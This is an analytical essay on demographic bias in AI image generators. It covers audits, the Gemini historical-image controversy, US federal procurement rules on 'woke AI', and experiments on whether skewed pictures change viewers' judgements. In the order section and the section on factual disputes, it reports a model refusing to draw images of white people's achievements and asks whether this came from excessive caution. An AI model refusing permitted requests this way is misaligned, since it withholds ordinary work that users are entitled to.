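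With only ten pictures per cell, an observed share of 50 percent is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent. Some reported percentages, such as 29 and 71, are impossible with ten pictures, which suggests that a few were excluded during annotation or analysis. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo also ran with fixed random seeds, which may have made their pictures more alike. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a shift from ten men to ten women.

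Raza and colleagues found 64 percent women and 4 percent White people in DALL·E 3 images made with plain prompts, while OpenAI reported 14 percent women and 90 percent White people. The two tests used different prompts, but the gap is very large for what was supposedly the same model. Automatic prompt rewriting may explain it, as it may explain the conflict between BAFIS and the Finnish study. If so, both tests measured the combined effect of DALL·E 3 and the rewriting.

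### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that used Gemini's mistake in an argument about government purchases. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) doesn't name Google, but it describes a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. It also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.

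The administration's case is that Americans will depend on AI for information, and that developers who build a social agenda into a model make its answers less reliable. The order accepts that the government should be hesitant to regulate the private market. As a buyer, however, the government has a duty not to pay for models that sacrifice truth to ideology. Agencies may therefore buy only large language models that follow two principles:

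1. Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
2. Ideological neutrality: the model must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's broad definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and intersectionality. Researchers rely on the concept of unconscious bias when they use the Implicit Association Test, and on intersectionality when they check whether a model leaves out Black women.

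The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed in December with its guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which required agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

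The order's first example is about pictures, but the order and the guidance are mainly about text. Agencies need to apply the guidance to image generators only when deciding which documents to request, and then only "where practicable". An agency could therefore follow the rules closely without testing whether an image generator depicts Vikings as Black.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause on AI. An early draft listed diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of prohibited dogmas, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text is milder and drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors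 must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test the models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time.

The clause took effect on October 19, and the GSA planned to add it to its government-wide schedule contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

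The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. In an October 20 memo, it gave its buyers templates for writing the two principles into contracts and reminded them that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### The critics' replies

Some critics think the rules are too vague to follow. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the government should test models for bias, but that "ideological content" means different things to different people (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considered the original principles unworkable technically and in contracts, and welcomed their removal from most of the clause.

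Others worry about political pressure. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) noted that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer, so companies would have to consider the administration's wishes when deciding on content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political use than the drafts, but said an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

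The rules could also discourage bias audits. Baker Botts, commenting on the early draft, warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though state laws increasingly require such tests. Hickok (2026) instead criticized OMB's guidance as too weak, because it lets vendors evaluate their own models and requires little review of existing contracts.

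The GSA clause is dangerously vague because it lets the government test for both bias and unsolicited ideological content but has no standard for deciding between them. Suppose a federal health agency buys a chatbot that can draw and asks it for ten pictures of a nurse for a leaflet. One official might report bias if all ten show white women, while another might report unsolicited ideological content if they show men and women of several ethnicities.

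### Which disagreements are about facts

People on both sides mostly agree about the historical pictures. The Founding Fathers were white men, and Google admitted that some of Gemini's images were inaccurate. The main factual dispute is why Gemini produced them. Musk attributed them to racism, while according to the order, a developer put diversity before accuracy. Raghavan described a reasonable default that Google had failed to restrict. Google's instructions to Gemini and its internal test results could show how far each account is right, and whether the refusals to draw white people came from a rule or from excessive caution. OpenAI's separate test is a reasonable way to check whether a given adjustment makes historical pictures less accurate.

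When someone asks for "a doctor", the invented doctor could be of any gender or ethnicity, so a single picture can't be false in the way that a picture of a Black George Washington is. A set of pictures could mislead people about the profession, but only if they take it as a sample of real doctors, and whether it misleads them then depends on the choice of reference distribution. The order's first principle, truthfulness, therefore supports the complaint about the Founding Fathers much better than it supports a general objection to varied doctors.

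The second principle does apply to doctors, but the two sides disagree about what counts as neutral. Supporters of the order can argue that changing a user's prompt to alter the race of the people shown is a political choice, while leaving the prompt alone is not. Their opponents can reply that an unadjusted model also reflects choices, such as which pictures the developer collected and filtered. OpenAI found, for example, that its filter for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. A developer who knows that a model draws mostly white men and doesn't change it has accepted that skew, though this is arguably different from creating it.

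Some requests fall between the two kinds. A picture of Pope John Paul II as a woman is plainly false, but "a pope" could mean one of the popes so far, all of them men, or an invented pope in a novel set in 2090. A Black pope would be plausible in the novel, and its author might want a woman. The sensible response may be to ask the user, or to show the rewritten prompt along with the picture. Showing the prompt might also satisfy the order, which lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions.

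## Do skewed images change the people who see them?

Both sides in the dispute over Gemini assumed that pictures of invented people influence real people. Many auditors assume so too, and their papers often warn of discrimination or discouraged students on the basis of a skewed count alone. Several recent experiments have tested parts of this claim and found that a few pictures can shift people's estimates of who does a job. There is little sign so far that the pictures change deeper attitudes, and none of the experiments tested whether they lead to someone losing a job.

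### From a score to a harm

For a low share of women among generated engineers to harm a real woman by changing how people act, five things have to happen:

1. Users ask for an engineer without saying which gender they want.
2. People see the pictures, either straight from the model or after a user has published some of them.
3. The pictures change what those people believe or feel.
4. The people then act differently, for example when they hire someone or choose a course of study.
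5. Someone ends up worse off than she would have been if the pictures had been more balanced.

An occupation audit shows what a model draws when a user makes such a request, but not how often users make one.

A very large number of people probably see generated pictures. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, cite an estimate that 15 billion of these pictures circulate online. But they also cite an average viewing time of only 1.7 seconds for an image on a phone.

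Users also choose which pictures to publish. If one in every four engineers a model offers is a woman and users publish her picture half the time, readers see equal numbers of women and men. If users never publish her picture, readers see only men, though the model's audit score is the same in both cases. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments on this choice with 2,994 American adults. People made fewer stereotyped choices when the generator offered fewer stereotyped pictures. Knowing about the problem was not enough to stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless, so developers can't rely on users to correct the skew.

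### What image-search experiments had found

Psychologists and computer scientists had studied similar questions with search engines. In 2015 Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson changed the mix of women and men in image-search results and asked people to estimate women's share of each occupation. The pictures determined about 7 percent of the later estimate on average. If w is the weight that someone gives to the pictures, then

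new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × share in the pictures

Someone who thinks 20 percent of engineers are women, and then sees results in which 10 percent are, would revise their estimate to 0.93 × 20 + 0.07 × 10 = 19.3 percent.

Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio (2022) used obscure jobs that few people have expectations about, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Participants who had seen strongly male results favored men more in hypothetical hiring decisions than participants who had seen more balanced ones. This study comes closer than the others to connecting pictures with hiring, but its findings may not generalize to jobs such as engineer and nurse, which people already associate with a gender.

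Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) had people search Google for either images or written descriptions of occupations. Those who searched for images showed more gender bias afterwards than those who searched for descriptions. This suggests that pictures convey stereotypes more strongly than text, but it doesn't show how much a more balanced set of pictures would have helped.

### Six pictures and a percentage

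After their audit of SDXL, Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki ran four survey experiments, which they report in the same paper, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. Each participant saw six generated pictures, answered questions about each, such as the person's age and perceived race, and then estimated a percentage. For each percentage, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. The table shows how the skewed sets affected the estimates.

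| Question | Skewed set | Varied set | Skewed set compared with no pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White? | Six White people | One person from each of six races | No significant change |
| What percentage of US accountants, math scientists or tailors are men? | Six men | Three men and three women | Higher estimate |
| What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair | Higher estimate |
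| What percentage of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | Six women with head coverings | Three with and three without | Higher estimate |

The varied sets lowered the estimates for all four questions. Telling participants that an artist had made the pictures, instead of an AI system, made no significant difference.

AlDahoul and colleagues call a lower estimate a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate can be less accurate. Only one in six people in the varied set of journalists was White, so seeing it could have worsened the estimate of someone who correctly believed that a clear majority of American journalists are White.

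The design also makes an effect likely. Participants were asked about percentages just after recording the race or gender of six chefs or accountants, so it was natural to treat the pictures as evidence. Their answers show that people use generated pictures this way when they have little other information, but not that anyone would give the same answer a week later or treat an accountant differently.

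### Forty-eight pictures and an implicit measure

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) looked for a change in attitudes that people might not report. They ran three studies with 1,881 American participants, who believed they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu, saw four pictures for each, and said how many looked like real photographs. The menu had 12 occupations, six stereotyped as male and six as female, and six neutral prompts, such as a bird or a DVD.

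The pictures came from SDXL. Given a neutral prompt for each occupation, it produced the stereotypical gender at least 79 percent of the time. Only 2 percent of the software developers it generated looked like women, while women make up about 20 percent of software developers in the American workforce. The researchers had to request women physicists and male nurses explicitly to create the other conditions.

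Afterwards, participants took a version of the Implicit Association Test that measures whether they link men more than women with brilliance, using friendliness as the comparison. A higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance. These were the average scores:

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| Only the neutral prompts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
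| Expected gender in four of four pictures | 0.18 | – | – |
| Expected gender in three of four | 0.15 | – | – |
| Expected gender in two of four | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Expected gender in none of four | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score. Contrary to expectation, people who saw only stereotyped workers scored 0.05 standard deviations lower than people who saw only neutral objects. The 95 percent interval still includes an increase in bias of up to 0.16, so a small harmful effect remains possible.

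Counter-stereotypic pictures, such as four women physicists, lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study. In the second, they lowered it by 0.21 compared with no pictures (barely significant) and by 0.13 compared with neutral pictures (not significant). In the third, the score was slightly higher than with neutral pictures. Weighting the three comparisons with neutral pictures by sample size gives an average reduction of about 0.11, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.23. In the first study, the score also did not change steadily as the share of counter-stereotypic pictures rose, since the balanced set produced the highest score.

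Sim and colleagues suggest that the third study failed because it took place in February 2025, when participants may have been tired of news about diversity and AI. That explanation is possible but untested, and the true effect may instead be smaller than the first study indicated.

They also suggest that stereotyped pictures had no effect because participants already had a strong bias. This is harder to accept, because a score of 0.20 left room for the bias to rise. It is at the bottom of the range that two of the same researchers call "small" in a later study of hiring. However, pictures of male physicists probably surprised few people, and pictures that match expectations may give viewers no reason to adjust.

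None of the pictures changed what participants said they believed about men and brilliance. In the first two studies, more frequent users of image generators held more sexist views, which Sim and colleagues mention as a possible effect of long-term exposure. But people with sexist views may use these tools more for other reasons. For instance, men scored higher on the measures of sexism, and if they also use image generators more often, that could explain part of the link.

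Some results for particular groups are too inconsistent to rely on. Frequent users responded more to balanced and counter-stereotypic pictures only in the first study, and the pictures' effect varied with age only in the second.

### Choosing a financial manager

Glickman and Sharot asked 100 participants to look at photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (Asian, Black and White), and pick the one most likely to be a financial manager. Each participant did this 100 times with different photographs. Half of them then saw pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 85 percent of which showed White men. The other half saw abstract fractal patterns. The pictures appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds, 100 times, for two and a half minutes in total. All participants then repeated the task.

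The group that saw the generated managers chose White men 32.4 percent of the time before seeing them and 38.2 percent after. The fractal group's rate fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points (95 percent interval: 1 to 13), so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task produced the same result.

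Most of the increase in White men's share came from women, whose combined share of the choices fell from 46.3 to 41.6 percent. Asian women accounted for about two thirds of that drop.

Choosing who is "most likely" to be a financial manager is a guess about the world, not a preference for White men in the job. Participants had also just seen hundreds of pictures labelled as financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Even so, the task resembles everyday judgement more than estimating a percentage does, because people often guess a stranger's job from appearance.

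Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that viewers could not reliably report whether pictures influence them. Participants judged how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, and an AI system then showed its own answer. A biased system increased the bias in people's independent judgements about as much as an accurate system increased their accuracy. Yet participants reported that the accurate system had influenced them more.

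In a related study of text, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) gave 782 people character descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and studied their first impressions. The researchers conclude that generative AI will amplify people's existing gender bias if it has no safeguards, and that safeguards can eliminate or even reverse the bias.

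### Why the results differ

The experiments on pictures measured different things after different amounts of exposure, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether stereotyped output makes people more biased.

| Experiment | Pictures of people | What researchers measured | Effect of stereotyped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | 6, with questions about each | Estimated percentages | Higher estimates in three of four studies |
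| Sim and colleagues | 48 | Speed of association with brilliance | None detected |
| Glickman and Sharot | 300 brief viewings | Choice of likely financial manager | About 7 points more choices of White men |

The pictures can probably change estimates and guesses about a job more easily than associations built up over a lifetime. They give direct, if poor, information about who does the job, but only indirect information about whether men are brilliant, because a viewer would first have to connect physicists with brilliance.

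In the formula for the search experiments, the effect of pictures also depends on what people expected. In an invented example, people think that 75 percent of journalists are White and give six pictures a weight of 7 percent. An all-White set would raise their estimate to 76.75 percent, and a set in which one person in six is White would lower it to about 71 percent. The varied set moves the estimate more than twice as far because it is further from what people expected. This could explain why the varied pictures had a significant effect and the all-White ones did not. This explanation fits Sim and colleagues' first study less well, since balanced pictures of physicists should also have differed from expectations but did not lower the score.

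The amount of exposure does not explain much on its own. AlDahoul and colleagues found clear effects with the fewest pictures. Repetition could still matter for people who see skewed pictures every week. If b is the original estimate, s is the share in the pictures, and a person sees n similar sets, repeating the calculation gives

estimate after n sets = s + (b − s)(1 − w)ⁿ

With b = 20, s = 10 and w = 0.07, the estimate falls to 14.8 percent after ten sets and 10.3 percent after fifty. This assumes that the person gives each set the same weight, forgets nothing, and meets no engineers in real life. Glickman and Sharot did find that repetition matters in one of their other tasks, in which participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. After feedback from a system that leaned towards "sad", participants' "sad" answers rose from 51 percent in the first block of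 trials to 61 percent in the sixth.

Each of the main results comes from a single sitting. Sim and colleagues invited some participants back for another test about ten weeks later, but they left the details to an appendix. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long the bias lasts.

The experiments also compared extremes, such as all men with all women or skewed pictures with none. Audits usually report smaller differences, such as 10 percent women in one model's pictures and 20 percent in another's. An experiment on a difference of that size would need far more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

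n = 15.7/d²

people in each group. For an effect of 0.3, this gives about 175, which is roughly what Sim and colleagues used. Suppose that going from no women physicists to all women had an effect of 0.3, and that the effect were proportional to the change. A change of ten percentage points would then have an effect of 0.03, and detecting it would take more than 17,000 people per group.

Participants in these studies didn't write their own prompts or use the pictures for anything. Most were Americans, or people on paid survey platforms, and the researchers had too few non-binary participants to analyze separately. The experiments mainly studied viewers' judgements of other people, so none of the three would detect the effect on a girl who sees only male engineers and decides against engineering.

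### What viewers said they wanted

In their third study, Sim and colleagues also asked participants which policy an image generator should follow. Forty-four percent wanted it to show women and men in their real shares of each occupation, and 32.4 percent wanted equal numbers. Another 18.3 percent said it didn't matter. Four percent wanted it to show more women than men, to reduce inequality, and 1.3 percent wanted it to exaggerate existing differences.

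The pictures participants had just seen influenced some of their answers. Most women who had seen only neutral pictures preferred accuracy, but women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures of workers leaned towards equal numbers. Men mostly preferred accuracy whatever they had seen. A company that surveyed its users before and after changing its model might therefore get different answers.

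The 4 percent figure doesn't directly measure what people thought of the counter-stereotypic pictures. The survey described a policy of showing more women than men, whereas the pictures included male nurses and receptionists as well as women physicists, so someone could like the pictures but dislike the policy.

Almost nobody wanted exaggeration, but SDXL's pictures of software developers exaggerated the imbalance tenfold. A preference for accuracy still leaves open which workforce figures to use.

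### Decisions about applicants

The best evidence that biased AI output can change who gets an opportunity comes from AI recommendations rather than images. In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. For each job, they read five men's résumés and chose three of the men to interview. Two White men and two men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic) were equally qualified. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision to interview him.

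Participants first decided without advice, then with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers actually set the recommendations themselves. Some were neutral. The moderately biased ones copied preferences that the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed them, and the severely biased ones recommended every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. For high-status jobs, participants chose both White candidates and only one of the others at these rates:

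| Recommendations | Decisions with a White majority (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Neutral | 49 |
| Moderately favor White candidates | 75 |
| Severely favor White candidates | 90 |
| Moderately favor the other group | 25 |
| Severely favor the other group | 9 |

There were three interview places for four qualified men, so one group always received two and the other received one. Without advice, each qualified man had about a 75 percent chance of an interview. When the advice severely favored White candidates, the White men's chances rose to 95 percent and the other men's fell to 55. If the jobs were real, that would be allocational harm on a large scale.

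However, the four men were equally qualified, so participants had no strong reason to prefer one and could easily accept the AI's choice. Recruiters may resist more when the system recommends someone who is plainly worse. But even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices substantially towards them.

The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, announced in November 2025 that bias dropped by 13 percent when participants took an implicit association test first. The paper is less definite, because although the order of the tasks mattered differently for high-status and low-status jobs, none of the comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings, the researchers argue that requiring a person to review AI decisions isn't enough, because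 the system may already have influenced that person. The experiment supports this conclusion well, at least for close choices between applicants.

This study tested recommendations about particular applicants, so it does not prove that biased image generators keep people from getting jobs. A picture of a male engineer isn't about any particular applicant. To affect the same decision, it would have to change the recruiter's general expectations, and that change would have to last until the recruiter read the résumés and outweigh what they contained. An experiment could test this by showing recruiters skewed or balanced pictures before they read the résumés, without giving them recommendations. Sim and colleagues list hiring among the questions they leave for later work.

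### Output that upsets people without changing their minds

Skewed images can also hurt viewers without changing their beliefs or behavior. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish pragmatic harm, a measurable change in how people think about or treat a group, from experiential harm, the bad feelings people report. They studied errors in software that labels objects in photographs. For example, a search for "oven" might return a picture that shows a woman but no oven.

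First they asked 80 people which of 80 objects were stereotypes of men or women. Only 13 objects, such as handbags and trucks, were chosen by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody picked 18 others, including keyboards, although an earlier study had treated the software's link between men and keyboards as a stereotype. A statistical difference between groups, such as one in an occupation audit, may therefore not match a stereotype people recognize.

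In the next experiment, 600 people saw search pages that wrongly linked women with ovens, men with ovens, or women with a neutral object such as a bowl. Wang and colleagues then measured participants' beliefs and attitudes, and had them write tags and captions for pictures. They found no significant differences.

The results for feelings were different, and measuring only beliefs would have made stereotypical errors look harmless. When another 100 people rated errors from 0 to 9 for how personally harmful they found them, stereotypical errors scored 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. The gap was 1.06 points among women and a non-significant 0.18 among men.

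In a final study with 300 people, however, participants found errors that broke a stereotype more upsetting than errors that fitted one when the objects were things people wear. The effect was stronger in men. Wrongly matching a man with lipstick bothered them more than wrongly matching a woman with lipstick. Wang and colleagues suspect that anxiety about masculinity or hostility to trans people explains such reactions, and think developers should give them less weight.

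That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to define harm by what people feel. Participants' ratings can't show which of two equally upset people has a good complaint. To discount the men's reaction, a researcher needs a reason besides the ratings to think nothing is wrong with showing a man in lipstick.

### Does representational harm need effects?

These studies bear on a disagreement about what representational harm means. Some hold that a demeaning portrayal wrongs a group even if it changes nobody's beliefs, feelings or behavior, while others hold that it is harmful only if it affects people. Among researchers who take the term from Barocas, Crawford and their colleagues, many treat the portrayal itself as the harm, but Sim and colleagues summarize the idea as unfair depiction that affects beliefs about a group and, through those beliefs, its members' experiences and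 status.

In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas, a case that makes the first view attractive. People could tell this was wrong without an experiment, and evidence that users thought no worse of Black people afterwards would not have excused it. A person can wrong someone without making them worse off, for example by secretly reading their diary and telling nobody. A company that demeans people in a public product may wrong them in a similar way.

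This reasoning applies less easily to a count. If a model draws 95 male engineers and five female ones, none of the hundred pictures needs to demean anyone. The complaint must be that there are too few women, which raises the question of how many there should be. Anyone could see what was wrong with the gorilla label, but someone who asks for one engineer and gets a man can't see that the model rarely draws women. The complaint is stronger when a group never appears. If no prompt produces a Native American engineer, Native Americans can reasonably object without first showing that the omission changed anyone's mind.

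Calling a skew harmful only if it affects people pushes researchers to check its consequences rather than assume them. It also explains why the same skew might matter in a school textbook but not in an unused folder of test images. But effects can be real and still hard to detect. Wang and colleagues think their short experiment probably missed harms that build up over years and come from all parts of society. If developers waited for proof, they could keep demeaning a group for a long time on the grounds that no study had isolated their contribution.

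Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, take a position between the two. They want the definition to include harm to people's thoughts and feelings as well as effects on behavior. On their account, if a set of pictures makes a woman feel out of place in engineering, it has harmed her, even if she takes an engineering job anyway. Their definition still requires an effect on someone, so it doesn't cover a demeaning picture that affects no one.

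*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin to separate the act a language model's output performs from its real-world effects. Someone who says that the ice is thin performs the act of warning, and may also frighten the listener. It is still a warning if the listener feels no fear. Similarly, a language model's output can stereotype, demean or erase a group, and the framework reserves the word "harm" for the real-world effects of that output.

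With this vocabulary, an auditor can report that a model demeans a group, and argue that this is unacceptable, without claiming to have measured anyone's injury. People who think demeaning a group is wrong in itself may feel that the framework excludes their view, since it doesn't let them call the act a harm. They can still call it a wrong, and give that as a sufficient reason to fix the model.

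### What each view requires of a test

If the portrayal itself is the problem, a test has to examine how the output shows people. It needs definitions of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing that readers can dispute, and judges who understand what a picture means to the group in it. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared computational measures of fairness in image tagging with four types of representational harm. They found no one-to-one match, so no single measure can show whether a system is fair. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Laird, Barocas and colleagues therefore propose several techniques for each of five harms.

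An occupation count can help with such a test mainly by showing that a group is absent. To find out whether the women among the engineers are depicted as note-takers, an auditor could show the pictures to women engineers and ask what each person seems to be doing, who is in charge, and whether anything about the portrayal is degrading. Their answers would be evidence about the content, and any disagreement among them would be worth reporting.

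If harm means effects on people, a test for it needs participants, a comparison group and an outcome that matters. One design would use careers advisers, who influence real decisions. Researchers could illustrate the same leaflets with pictures from two models ranked far apart in an audit, and give each adviser one version to use for several months. A third group would get leaflets without people in them. All the advisers would then recommend courses for invented pupils who differ only in gender or ethnicity, and the researchers would compare the recommendations across the groups. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take nearly 1,600 advisers in each group, which is expensive but possible for a large company or a government.
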